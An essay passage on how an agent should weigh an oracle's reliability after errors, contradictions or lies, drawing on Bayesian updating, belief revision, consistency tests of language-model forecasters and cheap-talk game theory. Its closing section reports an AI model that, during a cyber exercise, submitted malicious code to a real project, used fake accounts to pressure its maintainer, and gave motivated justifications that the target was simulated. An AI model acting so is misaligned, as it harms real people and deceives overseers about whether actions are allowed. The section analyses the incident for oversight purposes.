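Degrees of belief make the mistake easier to see. An agent with a credence of 0.999 can correctly predict that if the oracle disagrees, the oracle will probably be wrong. After the oracle disagrees, the agent should still assign a probability of 0.97 to the oracle being wrong, but its own chance of being wrong has risen from 1 in 1,000 to about 27 in 1,000. Evidence that is probably misleading still counts, and several pieces of it can overturn the belief. Only an agent with a credence of exactly 1 could dismiss them all, and certainty has its own problems.

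In *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion argues that people are obliged to update on evidence that is available and undefeated, meaning they have no good reason to discount it. A dated photograph of the dry quay is a reason to discount the oracle's answer somewhat, but disliking the answer is not.

### Independent checks

The best remedy is to find evidence about the oracle that doesn't depend on the disputed belief. Suppose the agent that started at 0.999 asks five similar questions whose answers it can look up, and the oracle gets them all right. The chance that the oracle is reliable rises from 0.29 to 0.93, and the credence that the quay was dry falls from 0.97 to 0.92. More correct answers would hardly lower that credence below 0.91. By then, the most likely explanation is that a reliable oracle has made a rare error, and the agent would need new evidence about Friday to learn more.

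Other sources can provide that evidence. Suppose a second oracle and then a third also report that the quay flooded. Each is as trustworthy as the first originally was, and the oracles' errors are independent.

| Oracles that say the quay flooded | Credence that it was dry | Chance that the first oracle is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| One | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Two | 0.56 | 0.58 |
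| Three | 0.04 | 0.94 |

McGrew answers the worry that her analysis might encourage confirmation bias by pointing out that agreement from another independent witness can restore the credibility an earlier witness lost. The effect is stronger when there are many possible false answers, because independent sources seldom make the same mistake. If a third witness in the lottery also names ticket 2, the probability that the second told the truth rises from 0.43 to more than 0.99.

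People respond similarly to corroboration. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, asked 100 people to estimate the chance of a UK stock market crash within six months, and the average estimate was 32 per cent. When an economist said that a crash was certain, participants thought a crash more likely and the economist less reliable. After two more economists agreed, their trust in the first one rose again, although that economist had said nothing new. Their trust fell when they learned that all three had studied at the same school and used the same models, and it fell further if the school had a poor reputation.

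The participants were right to care about the shared background. If all three oracles read the same river gauge, one blocked pipe can make them all wrong at once, and the second and third answers may add almost nothing to the first. An agent that wants a useful second opinion should look for a source that could be right when the first is wrong, such as a neighbour who was on the quay that Friday.

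## What follows when an oracle contradicts itself, or when an agent was certain of it?

When the oracle answers yes to both "Will the quay flood on Friday?" and "Will the quay stay dry all Friday?", the agent knows without looking at the river that exactly one answer is wrong. The agent should go back to what it thought about Friday before asking, and trust the oracle only slightly less on other questions. This sounds like common sense, but it needs defending because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

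### How a contradiction spreads

Suppose the agent accepts everything the oracle tells it. It then accepts that the quay will flood on Friday, and can infer that either the quay will flood on Friday or the town hall is on fire, since an either-or statement is true whenever one of its parts is. But it also accepts that the quay won't flood on Friday, so it must conclude that the town hall is on fire. The same steps would prove any other statement, including that the town hall is not on fire. Logicians call this the principle of explosion, and the French philosopher William of Soissons first proved it in the twelfth century.

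An agent that reasons classically has to discard at least one of the two contradictory answers. To keep both, it would have to give up a rule of inference.

The American logician Nuel Belnap took this second course in the 1970s, in "How a Computer Should Think". He had in mind a computer that answers questions from a database. As *Multiple-valued Logics* describes the setting, the computer's informants are each reliable overall but sometimes wrong about a particular statement. Under Belnap's scheme, the computer gives each statement one of four values:

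| Value | What the informants have told the computer |
|---|---|
| True | Someone has asserted the statement and nobody has denied it |
| False | Someone has denied it and nobody has asserted it |
| Both | Someone has asserted it and someone has denied it |
| None | Nobody has asserted or denied it |

The four values in Belnap-Dunn logic describe the information in the database. According to *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (2024), "both" means that the computer has received contradictory information, so using this value doesn't require anyone to believe that a quay is flooded and dry at once.

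An either-or statement counts as asserted if at least one of its parts does. A conclusion follows from premises only if it counts as asserted whenever all of them do. In the example, the statement that the quay will flood has the value "both", and the statement that the town hall is on fire has the value "none". "The quay will flood or the town hall is on fire" therefore counts as asserted, as does "The quay won't flood", but "The town hall is on fire" doesn't, so the last step of the proof fails. A user who asks about the fire learns that the computer has no information about it.

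This protection blocks some ordinary inferences. If informants report that a boat is at either the upper or the lower quay, and that it isn't at the upper one, Belnap's rules don't allow the computer to conclude that it is at the lower one, even though no reports conflict. The four values also don't show how many times a statement was asserted or denied, so one with 200 assertions and one denial gets the same value, "both", as one with a single assertion and a single denial. That value alone doesn't give an office enough information to decide whether to move its boats before Friday.

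Later logicians have added truth values to Belnap's four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices*, four values suffice only if the informants report plain truth or falsity. A server that collects reports from several of Belnap's computers may receive "true" from one and "both" from another, and it needs 16 values to record every such combination. A computer that takes reports from that server needs 65,536, although the rules of inference stay the same. Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, adds a value for statements whose truth nobody can ever know, distinct from "not known yet". In that system, even the first step of the proof can fail, because a contradictory statement joined by "or" to one the computer is still working on counts as not known yet.

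### Friday's forecast and the oracle's reliability

Probability theory can supply the numbers that Belnap's values lack. Suppose, as in the Beta model, that the oracle has a fixed reliability r and that its errors are independent. Whether the quay floods or stays dry on Friday, the oracle got one of the two questions right and the other wrong, which has probability r(1 − r). Since the pair of answers is equally likely in both cases, it is no evidence about Friday. An agent that began with a credence of 0.30 in a flood and went up to 0.99 after the oracle's first yes would return to 0.30 after the second.

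The agent does learn something about the oracle. Whatever happens on Friday, the oracle has given one correct answer and one wrong one. After 200 correct answers and a uniform prior, the agent's belief about r was Beta(201, 1). The contradictory pair multiplies that curve by r(1 − r), which gives Beta(202, 2) and an expected reliability of

202/204 ≈ 99.0 per cent.

Trust in the oracle was 99.5 per cent before the contradiction. A single answer that the agent had checked and found false would have left trust at 201/203, very slightly lower than the contradiction leaves it, because the contradictory pair includes a success as well as a failure. A known error also lowers trust more than a contradiction does if the oracle might have broken down. In the earlier two-state example, one error after a long run of correct answers lowered trust to 74 per cent, while a contradiction lowers it only to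 about 82 per cent.

The contradiction also rules out a perfect oracle as surely as a proven error would.

The two answers cancel only if the oracle is equally good at both questions. Suppose it is right 99 per cent of the time on plain questions but 90 per cent on questions about something not happening. The agent should then give more weight to the plain answer, and its credence in a flood rises from 0.30 to 0.825. Language models have this kind of weakness. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that when researchers negated a question, models changed their answer only 29 to 63 per cent of the time. The problem also affected two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

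The agent should also check that the answers conflict. If the oracle predicts on Monday that the quay will flood, then predicts on Wednesday, after two days without rain, that the quay will stay dry, it may have updated its forecast.

### The preface paradox

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who has checked every statement in their book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that some errors surely remain. Each belief is reasonable, yet they cannot all be true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox.

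An agent that relies on a good oracle is in the same position as the author in the preface paradox, who believes each statement in a book but expects at least one to be wrong. Suppose the oracle is right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, and has answered 1,000 questions. The agent should give each answer a credence of 0.99, but the chance that all 1,000 are correct is only about 1 in 23,000. These credences are consistent. The agent runs into trouble if it rounds every 0.99 up to full acceptance and then reasons from all 1,000 answers at once. An argument that uses only three of the answers is much safer, because there is a 97 per cent chance that all three are correct.

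If the questions overlap, some of the errors will show up as contradictions. Suppose the agent asks the same oracle, for each of 100 days, whether the quay will flood and whether it will stay dry. The oracle has an 86 per cent chance of contradicting itself at least once. With only ten days, the chance is 18 per cent. An agent that abandons a source after one contradiction will therefore tend to lose the sources that answer the most questions, so the rate of contradictions is a fairer measure than whether there has ever been one.

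### When the agent was certain

An agent that was certain the oracle never errs can't use these calculations, because Bayes' rule is undefined when the evidence had zero probability. Following Cromwell's rule would have prevented the problem, but people treat many things as settled, and the American philosopher Isaac Levi thought they were right to do so.

*The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson, 2006) explains that Levi followed the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in holding that the mere logical possibility of error is no reason to doubt something. For Levi, an agent's full beliefs are the things it takes as settled, and they determine which possibilities it takes seriously when it plans or investigates. He also held that an agent can be certain of something now and still accept that new evidence may lead it to give the belief up.

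Such an agent can still get into trouble by trusting a good source. Suppose it fully believes that the quay was dry last Friday, and it routinely adds the oracle's answers to its beliefs without weighing each one. If the oracle says that the quay flooded that day, the agent adds this answer and now fully believes a contradiction. It can no longer tell serious possibilities from the rest, because nothing is consistent with what it believes. The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors called this state "epistemic hell".

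Olsson objected in 2003 that Levi had left an agent with inconsistent beliefs no rational way to restore consistency. The agent would have to use its current beliefs to decide which one to give up, and inconsistent beliefs are useless for making decisions. Levi (2003), in *Contracting From Epistemic Hell is Routine*, conceded that the agent cannot resolve the inconsistency by deliberating, but argued that it can follow a routine it designed while its beliefs were still consistent. For example, a harbour office might decide in advance that whenever the oracle contradicts the harbour log, the staff will suspend judgement about both and send someone to look for flood damage.

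Levi's reply works well for conflicts that somebody has foreseen but less well for others, and it leaves open whether the routine should also suspend trust in the oracle. *A Peircean Approach to Programs for Routine Expansion of Belief* (2021) disagrees with Levi about when an agent should question the reliability of a routine that has led to such a conflict, and argues that Levi's position clashes with Peirce's criticism of unscientific ways of settling opinion. The philosopher Otávio Bueno, whose argument Olsson summarises, suggests that Levi should allow inconsistent beliefs instead of treating them as a breakdown, which is closer to Belnap's approach.

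An agent with a credence of 0.999 that the quay was dry would have needed no emergency plan, because it could have used joint updating to work out how much to doubt its memory and how much to doubt the oracle.

### Belief revision and trust

The best-known theory of how to give up full beliefs is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. When new information conflicts with what the agent believes, the agent looks at the largest parts of its beliefs that are compatible with the new information. It selects the best of these, keeps the beliefs they share, and adds the new information.

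Suppose the agent believes that everything the oracle says is true, and that the oracle said the quay would flood. Then the agent sees that the quay is dry. It can give up the general belief or its memory of what the oracle said, and will probably give up the former. What it should now think about the oracle's other answers depends on what else it believed. If it already believed that the oracle is usually right, it can fall back on that. If it didn't, AGM can't derive such a belief from the oracle's track record, and the agent may be left with no reason to believe anything the oracle says.

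AGM also assumes that the agent always accepts the newest information. If the oracle says that the quay will flood and then says that it will stay dry, the agent ends up believing the second answer merely because it came last. Two later theories account for how much the agent trusts the source.

In *Trust as a precursor to belief revision*, Hunter and Booth (2018) have the agent filter each report before revising its beliefs. The agent groups together situations that it doesn't trust the source to tell apart, then weakens each report so that it no longer distinguishes situations within a group. For example, an agent might trust the oracle to tell a flooded quay from a dry one, but not to measure depth. If the oracle reports 40 centimetres of water, the agent learns only that the quay has flooded. After a failure, the agent can merge the groups that the oracle has confused and leave the rest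 alone. Total distrust would put every situation in a single group, so no report could be informative. Hunter and Booth also prove that a source can sometimes gain by giving misleading information to an agent that filters reports this way.

Konieczny, Perrotin and Pino Pérez, in *Belief Reconfiguration*, instead rank the sources by comparing their messages with facts that the agent knows for certain, such as what it has seen. The agent then replays all the messages it has received, starting with those from the least reliable source, so that messages from more reliable sources override the others. In one of their examples, adapted here to a harbour, Ann has said that the ferry isn't running and, separately, that the quay is dry. Bill has said that the ferry is running, and later that it is running and the quay is wet. The agent believes Bill, whose message is more recent. Then it sees that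 the ferry isn't running. Both of Bill's messages were wrong about the ferry, so he drops below Ann in the ranking, and the agent goes back to believing that the quay is dry, although it has learned nothing new about the quay.

The theory can also penalise sources for contradicting themselves, but Konieczny and colleagues treat this as optional. A source that changes its story may be correcting a mistake, and a penalty would discourage that. They also acknowledge that sources can manipulate most of their scoring methods. A source could build a good record by sending many true but uninformative messages, such as that the sky is blue, before telling an important lie.

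### Choosing a new theory after a surprise

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2010), an economics paper, proposes a different remedy for the agent who was certain. The agent has several theories in mind, each with a weight, but uses only the one with the greatest weight. It applies Bayes' rule within that theory unless the theory gave the evidence a probability at or below some threshold. In that case, the agent rejects that theory, updates the weights of all its theories in light of the evidence, and adopts whichever now has the greatest weight.

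Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.90 to the theory that the oracle never errs, 0.08 to the theory that it errs on 1 per cent of questions, and 0.02 to the theory that it tosses a coin. The agent acts as if it were certain that the oracle is perfect. The oracle then gives 200 correct answers followed by a wrong one, which has zero probability under the theory that it never errs. The agent returns to its list and multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of the whole record under that theory. The result is 0.08 × 0.99<sup>200</sup> × 0.01, or about 0.0001, for the theory of 1 per cent errors, and 0.02 × 0.5<sup>201</sup>, which is practically zero, for the coin-tossing theory. The agent adopts the theory of 1 per cent errors and gives the next answer a 99 per cent chance of being correct.

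If the agent instead forgets the record and considers only the wrong answer, the updated weights are 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0008 for the hypothesis that the oracle errs 1 per cent of the time and 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 for the hypothesis that it tosses a coin. The agent then decides that the oracle tosses a coin, which amounts to total distrust.

With a threshold of zero, Ortoleva's agent follows Bayes' rule whenever the rule applies, and the model only adds a way to update when it doesn't. A higher threshold makes the agent react more strongly than Bayes' rule allows. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 5 per cent has a new oracle with no record. It gives a weight of 0.9 to the theory that the oracle errs 1 per cent of the time, and 0.1 to the theory that it answers by tossing a coin. The agent starts with the first theory, but the oracle's first answer is wrong. The theory gave this a 1 per cent chance,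 which is below the threshold, so the agent switches to the coin-tossing theory and its trust in the oracle falls from 99 to 50 per cent. A Bayesian who averaged the two theories would have gone from 94 to 57 per cent.

Ortoleva uses the model mainly to describe how people overreact to unexpected news, but also gives reasons it might be sensible to use one theory at a time. Considering many theories takes effort, and complicated ones can fit past data too closely and predict badly. The usual objection to departing from Bayes' rule is that it exposes the agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that an agent who seldom switches theories can lose only a little this way.

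Another problem with a positive threshold is that any sufficiently detailed record is improbable. If an oracle is known to be right 90 per cent of the time and answers 180 out of 200 questions correctly, it has done exactly as well as expected. Yet the probability of getting those successes and errors in that exact order is less than 1 in 10<sup>28</sup>. An agent that compared this figure with its threshold would reject a theory that fits perfectly. The agent should instead test something less specific, such as the number of errors.

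*Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) describes a special case of the model. The agent is an ordinary Bayesian until something happens that it thought impossible. It then adopts the highest belief on a ranked list of fallbacks that allows for what has happened. Like Levi's routine, the list has to exist before the surprise, and a badly designed one can make the agent disregard a long track record. If the belief that the oracle tosses a coin ranks second, just below the belief that it is perfect, the first error leads to total distrust even after 200 correct answers, because a coin could in principle have produced them.

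### Testing an oracle without an answer key

Contradictions are also useful to an agent that can't check any answers. If the oracle is right with probability r and its errors are independent, a question and its opposite will produce a contradiction with probability c = 2r(1 − r). Solving this for r gives

r = [1 + √(1 − 2c)]/2.

An oracle that contradicts itself on 2 per cent of such pairs is therefore right about 99 per cent of the time, and one that does so on 10 per cent is right about 95 per cent of the time. The equation has a second solution, 1 − r, because an oracle that is wrong 99 per cent of the time contradicts itself just as rarely as one that is right 99 per cent of the time, so the agent needs some other reason to think that the oracle is right more than half the time.

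Researchers use tests of this kind on language models that make forecasts, because the outcomes may not be known for years. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that a quay will flood and a 60 per cent chance that it will stay dry. It should be willing to pay 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the quay floods, and the same for a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. A trader who sells it both tickets collects £1.20 and pays out £1, whether or not the quay floods.

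They applied ten such checks to a range of models and compared the results with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. The best check tested whether the probability of one event, multiplied by the probability of a second event given the first, equalled the probability of both. On questions from forecasting websites, its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92. Checking whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to 100 per cent was much less dependable, with a correlation of 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles.

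Newer models do well on simple consistency checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models it tested did very well on two of these, including one that checked whether they rated bitcoin as no likelier to exceed $220,000 than $200,000. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models a harder test. For example, they had to judge whether a claim was true when they could infer how careful its source was only from the source's record. Suppose a model gives the source a 70 per cent chance of being careful, and gives the claim a 90 per cent chance of being true if the source is careful and 50 per cent if it isn't. The model should then give the claim an overall probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78 per cent. If it gives 60 per cent when asked directly, at least one of its answers is wrong.

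The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, answers with larger inconsistencies tended to be further from the truth. But finding an inconsistency wasn't enough to tell which answer to correct, since the calculated figure was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, while the direct answer had the smaller average error for Haiku and DeepSeek.

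Rewording a question can also expose faults that an ordinary accuracy test misses. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote four variations of each of 350 logic questions. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9 per cent of the original questions right, but it got all five versions right only 60.3 per cent of the time. If it had been equally accurate on every version and its errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 95 per cent. Most of the extra errors came from particular logical changes, such as double negatives, so its accuracy on the original questions was a poor guide to its accuracy on those. This test does need an answer key, because Gu and Chen count a set of answers as consistent only if all of them are correct.

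### Why consistent answers can be false

True answers never contradict each other, so a contradiction means at least one answer is wrong. But consistent answers can also be wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who gives every event a 50 per cent chance would pass several of their consistency checks. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to agree with each other, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. Training for accuracy seems more likely to improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that when researchers trained models on the outcomes of forecasts, the models also became less inconsistent.

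Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways of removing inconsistencies from the forecasts of a system built on GPT-5.1. For their own method, they trained a smaller model to read the system's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together.

| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in failures to add up to 100 per cent |
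|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Mathematical adjustment to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

Two methods removed every such failure, but they did less for accuracy than the two that left some, and one of them made the forecasts worse. Access to the reasoning mattered a good deal, since the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7 per cent without it.

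Some errors are also stable. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a language model repeats every time it is asked the same question. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but they made as many of these repeated errors or more. All four types of detection method it tested struggled to find them.

What an agent can learn from consistency therefore depends on the kind of fault it suspects. Suppose the oracle answers ten pairs of opposite questions without a contradiction. A source that is right 99 per cent of the time is about 840 times as likely to do this as one that tosses a coin. But an oracle that reads a gauge stuck at "high water" would also be consistent, because it would predict a flood every time, so the ten pairs are almost no evidence against a stuck gauge. Asking the same oracle more questions of this kind won't help, but consulting a source with different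 faults might. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that repeated errors often differ from one model to another, and detected many more of them by adding evidence from the internal workings of a second model.

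## When is complete distrust the right response?

The case for total distrust is strongest when a source is strategic, meaning it tells the truth only when that serves its aims. An agent should give a source's answers no weight if it learns that the source's aims oppose its own and can't tell which answers serve those aims. Most failures don't show that a source has opposing aims.

### The senses and the witness

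The best-known version of the maxim about past deceivers comes from René Descartes. In the first of his *Meditations* (1641), he observes that his senses have sometimes misled him, and that "it is prudent never to trust completely those who have deceived us even once". This advice rules out only complete trust, so it is much weaker than total distrust. An agent whose trust falls from certainty to 99 per cent after an error has followed the advice.

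Descartes then adds that the senses mislead mainly about things that are tiny or far away, and that he would have to be mad to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in his dressing gown. He goes on to doubt even this, first because he might be dreaming and later because a powerful and cunning demon might be deceiving him about everything. He goes this far because he is looking for beliefs he cannot doubt. He points out that his doubts can do no harm, since he is seeking knowledge and not deciding how to act. Someone with boats at the quay has to decide how to act, and can't wait for an oracle that is beyond doubt.

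The legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* means "false in one thing, false in everything". In its strict form, it requires a court to reject all of a witness's testimony once one part proves false. Historians trace its use in English law to the treason trials of the late seventeenth century.

The maxim traditionally applies only to deliberate falsehood. In 1822 Justice Joseph Story of the US Supreme Court wrote that courts should apply it when a witness has sworn falsely about something they could hardly have been mistaken about. A lie shows that the witness is willing to deceive the court, so it casts more doubt on the rest of their testimony than an honest mistake about the time of day would.

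Even a witness who lies about one thing may be truthful about another. Suppose a dockhand testifies that he was at work on Friday and that the water reached the top step of the quay. He was actually in a pub, and lied about it to keep his job. That gives him no reason to lie about the water, although it does raise the question of how he saw it. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore thought that the strict maxim, which requires jurors to reject everything a lying witness says, was false as a guide to life. He thought that jurors already knew the mild version, which only allows them to reject it. Many American courts now tell jurors that they may reject all the testimony of a witness who has lied about something important, but not that they must. In 1957 India's Supreme Court called the maxim merely a rule of caution.

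### An enemy that waits

A lie damages trust far more if it shows whose side the source is on. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust an adviser with unknown motives. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the agent wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and the agent can tell which only from the adviser's behaviour. An enemy therefore has a reason to build a reputation by giving accurate advice for a while, then use it to mislead the agent when enough is at stake.

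As a simplified example, suppose that either a friend or an enemy operates the oracle, and the agent puts the probability of a friend at 0.9. A friend always has the oracle tell the truth. The oracle will answer 200 small questions and then a large one. Acting on a true answer gains the agent £1 on each small question and £1,000 on the large one, and acting on a false answer loses the same amount. The enemy gains whatever the agent loses, and vice versa. After each question, the agent finds out whether the answer was true.

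An enemy who lies on the first question gains £1. The agent then knows that the operator is an enemy and ignores every later answer, so the enemy gains nothing more. An enemy does better to wait, because telling the truth on all 200 small questions loses £200, but lying on the large one then gains £1,000, for a profit of £800.

The agent can work out that a friend and a waiting enemy would both answer the small questions truthfully, so the 200 correct answers don't help it tell them apart. The probability of a friend is still 90 per cent, and so is the agent's trust in the answer to the large question. The rule of succession would have put that trust at 99.5 per cent, because it treats the large question as the same kind of question as the small ones.

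A record of truthful answers on small questions is more useful if an enemy would have been tempted to lie on them. If the last question were worth only £100, an enemy would lose £100 overall by waiting, so it would do better to lie at once. A single truthful answer would then show that the operator was a friend. But an enemy who cared only about the large question would lose nothing by telling the truth on the small ones, and would wait for almost any prize.

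### Lies and honest errors

In the example, one false answer proves that the operator is an enemy, because a friend's oracle is never wrong. Real friends make mistakes, so suppose instead that the oracle errs on 1 per cent of questions when its operator tries to be truthful, and that an enemy tries to be truthful on every small question but lies on the large one. The table gives the probability that the operator is an enemy after one error.

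| Before the error | After an error on a small question | After an error on the large question |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |

An error on a small question is no evidence against the operator's motives, since friends and enemies make such errors equally often. An enemy is a hundred times more likely than a friend to make an error on the large question. But as with breakdowns, such an error justifies near-total distrust only if the agent already thought that enemies were more common than honest errors.

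If the agent concludes that the operator is an enemy, believing the opposite of each answer can reveal the truth only for yes-or-no questions, where a source that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. With 16 possible answers, a lie would rule out only one of them.

But an enemy who notices that the agent is reversing the answers will start telling the truth. If the agent goes back to believing the answers, the enemy will go back to lying. The only stable outcome is for the enemy to make each answer as likely to be false as true. The agent can then learn nothing from the answers, so total distrust is the right response.

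This result depends on the two sides having completely opposed interests. When their interests conflict only in part, some information can still get through, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed with a model in 1982. For example, a salesperson may want a customer to spend a little too much, but not to buy something useless.

### Disbelief as a threat

An agent may also refuse to believe a liar in order to discourage lying. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, find this strategy in the saying "Fool me once, shame on you. Fool me twice, shame on me." Under this strategy, an adviser tells the truth, and if the agent ever catches a lie, it ignores everything the adviser says from then on.

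Suppose an adviser gains 1 from each question on which it tells the truth and the agent listens, 4 from a successful lie, and nothing when the agent ignores it. It also values each question at 90 per cent of the one before. Permanent honesty is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. A lie is worth only 4, because the agent ignores the adviser from then on. The threat of being ignored therefore keeps this adviser honest. It would fail with an adviser that valued each question at less than 75 per cent of the one before, since permanent honesty would then be worth less than 4.

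After a lie, permanent disbelief deprives the agent of useful advice and the adviser of any influence, so both would prefer to start again. Kivinen and Kuzmics compare this to a parent who threatens never to believe a child again but has no wish to carry out the threat. If the adviser expects the agent to relent at once, the threat no longer deters lying, because a lie brings in 4 now and another 9 from the honest relationship that follows, a total of 13, compared with 10 from never lying.

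They therefore look for arrangements that neither side would later want to abandon. They prove that no such arrangement gives the agent anything close to its best outcome, in which the adviser is always honest and the agent uses the information entirely for its own benefit. The agent has to compromise. For example, a minister who wants the truth from a civil servant may sometimes have to choose the policy the civil servant prefers, or act as if the civil servant's figures were accurate while knowing they are slightly exaggerated.

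In the simplest case, the agent punishes a lie but still believes what the adviser says afterwards. The adviser goes on telling the truth, and the agent sometimes uses what it learns to choose the option the adviser likes least. This hurts the adviser without losing the information.

In this model, both sides know each other's interests from the start, and the truth comes out after every question, so a lie reveals nothing new about the adviser's motives. In Sobel's model, a lie is informative because the agent doesn't know the adviser's motives at first. Once the agent concludes from the evidence that the adviser is an enemy, it loses nothing by ignoring the answers. But an agent that stops listening to a useful adviser as a punishment gives up valuable advice in the hope of better behaviour.

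Punishing a source is a decision about whether to rely on it, and needn't involve any change in trust. It makes sense only if the source, or someone who controls it, will respond. If a harbour office stops reading a blocked river gauge, the gauge won't clear itself, but the company that maintains it might send someone to clean it.

### Bounded distrust

People who completely distrust a source can lose a lot of information, even when the source is certainly biased. The American blogger Scott Alexander defended this view in "Bounded Distrust" (2022). He imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News and sees it report that a gunman has shot twenty people at Yankee Stadium, with live footage of the crowd running. Alexander thinks the viewer should believe the report, because biased outlets mislead people constantly but keep to certain rules, and inventing a mass shooting would break those rules.

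A *Washington Post* article portrayed Abraham Lincoln as a friend and admirer of Karl Marx. According to the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered Alexander in *On Bounded Distrust*, the article made this case mostly by insinuation. Lincoln read a newspaper for which Marx wrote, and he answered a letter from Marx with what was effectively a form letter. A careful reader can therefore accept the facts and reject the impression they create.

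Mowshowitz agrees that an untrustworthy source can still be informative, and gives several reasons for believing the report from Yankee Stadium. It is specific, people could quickly expose it if it were false, and Fox doesn't usually tell this kind of lie. The story also doesn't serve Fox's political interests. If a channel with a reason to exaggerate mass shootings made the same claim without footage, he would lower his confidence to about 95 per cent. The drop is small because the other reasons still apply.

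A biased oracle can still be completely reliable when it gives one particular answer. Suppose a company that sells sandbags runs the oracle, and the river floods on 10 per cent of days. The oracle warns of a flood before every real flood, but also before 30 per cent of days without one. Only 27 per cent of its warnings are then followed by a flood. But when the oracle forecasts no flood, it is always right, because the company has no reason to hide a flood. An agent who ignored the oracle altogether would lose a perfect forecast on 63 per cent of days. A fixed exaggeration is even easier to correct. If the company always adds 20 centimetres to the forecast depth, the agent can subtract them.

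Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree about whether the rules still hold. Mowshowitz thinks outlets face smaller penalties for breaking them than they used to, and now cross lines they once respected. He isn't sure where the current lines are, and he doubts anyone else knows them as well as Alexander assumes. He also warns that a source may use up its credibility on a single occasion, which he calls its "One Time", if it has enough to gain. Sobel's enemy does the same thing on the £1,000 question.

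Bounded distrust therefore works best for sources with a familiar motive, a long history and something to lose. The agent in the sandbag example had to know both who owned the oracle and how often it exaggerated. Someone who has just caught an unfamiliar source in a deliberate lie knows neither, and may be right to ignore the source until they learn more.

### A dishonest AI system

An incident in July 2026 raised the question of motive for an AI system. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the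 exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and AISI admitting that its own test design had partly enabled it.

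In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If it had good grounds for this, the fake accounts would look more like a move in a game than an attempt to deceive a real person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

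With about four of these edits, the model was more likely than not to acknowledge, when the researchers asked it separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it kept attacking in all 25 replays when they let it continue the task. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25.

They also asked each model they tested directly whether the maintainer was real, and found 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in the answers. In 12 per cent of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although it really was 2026. Every invalid justification supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, which was that the maintainer was simulated.

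Incompetence doesn't explain this pattern well, because random mistakes should sometimes have pointed the other way, and Mythos 5 made more mistakes of this kind than less capable Anthropic models did. Järviniemi and colleagues call it a form of "motivated reasoning", probably directed at finishing the task. They suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model complete its work, but they had little information about the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

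A bias towards finishing tasks is a sort of motive, but it differs from the motive of Sobel's enemy. An enemy protecting its reputation would have had little reason to acknowledge, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. The evidence fits the sandbag company better, because the false statements are biased in a predictable direction. An agent supervising such a model should give very little weight to its assurances that a target is simulated or that an action is allowed, especially when the task can't continue without them. On its own, the incident is much weaker evidence against statements that don't affect whether the model may proceed.

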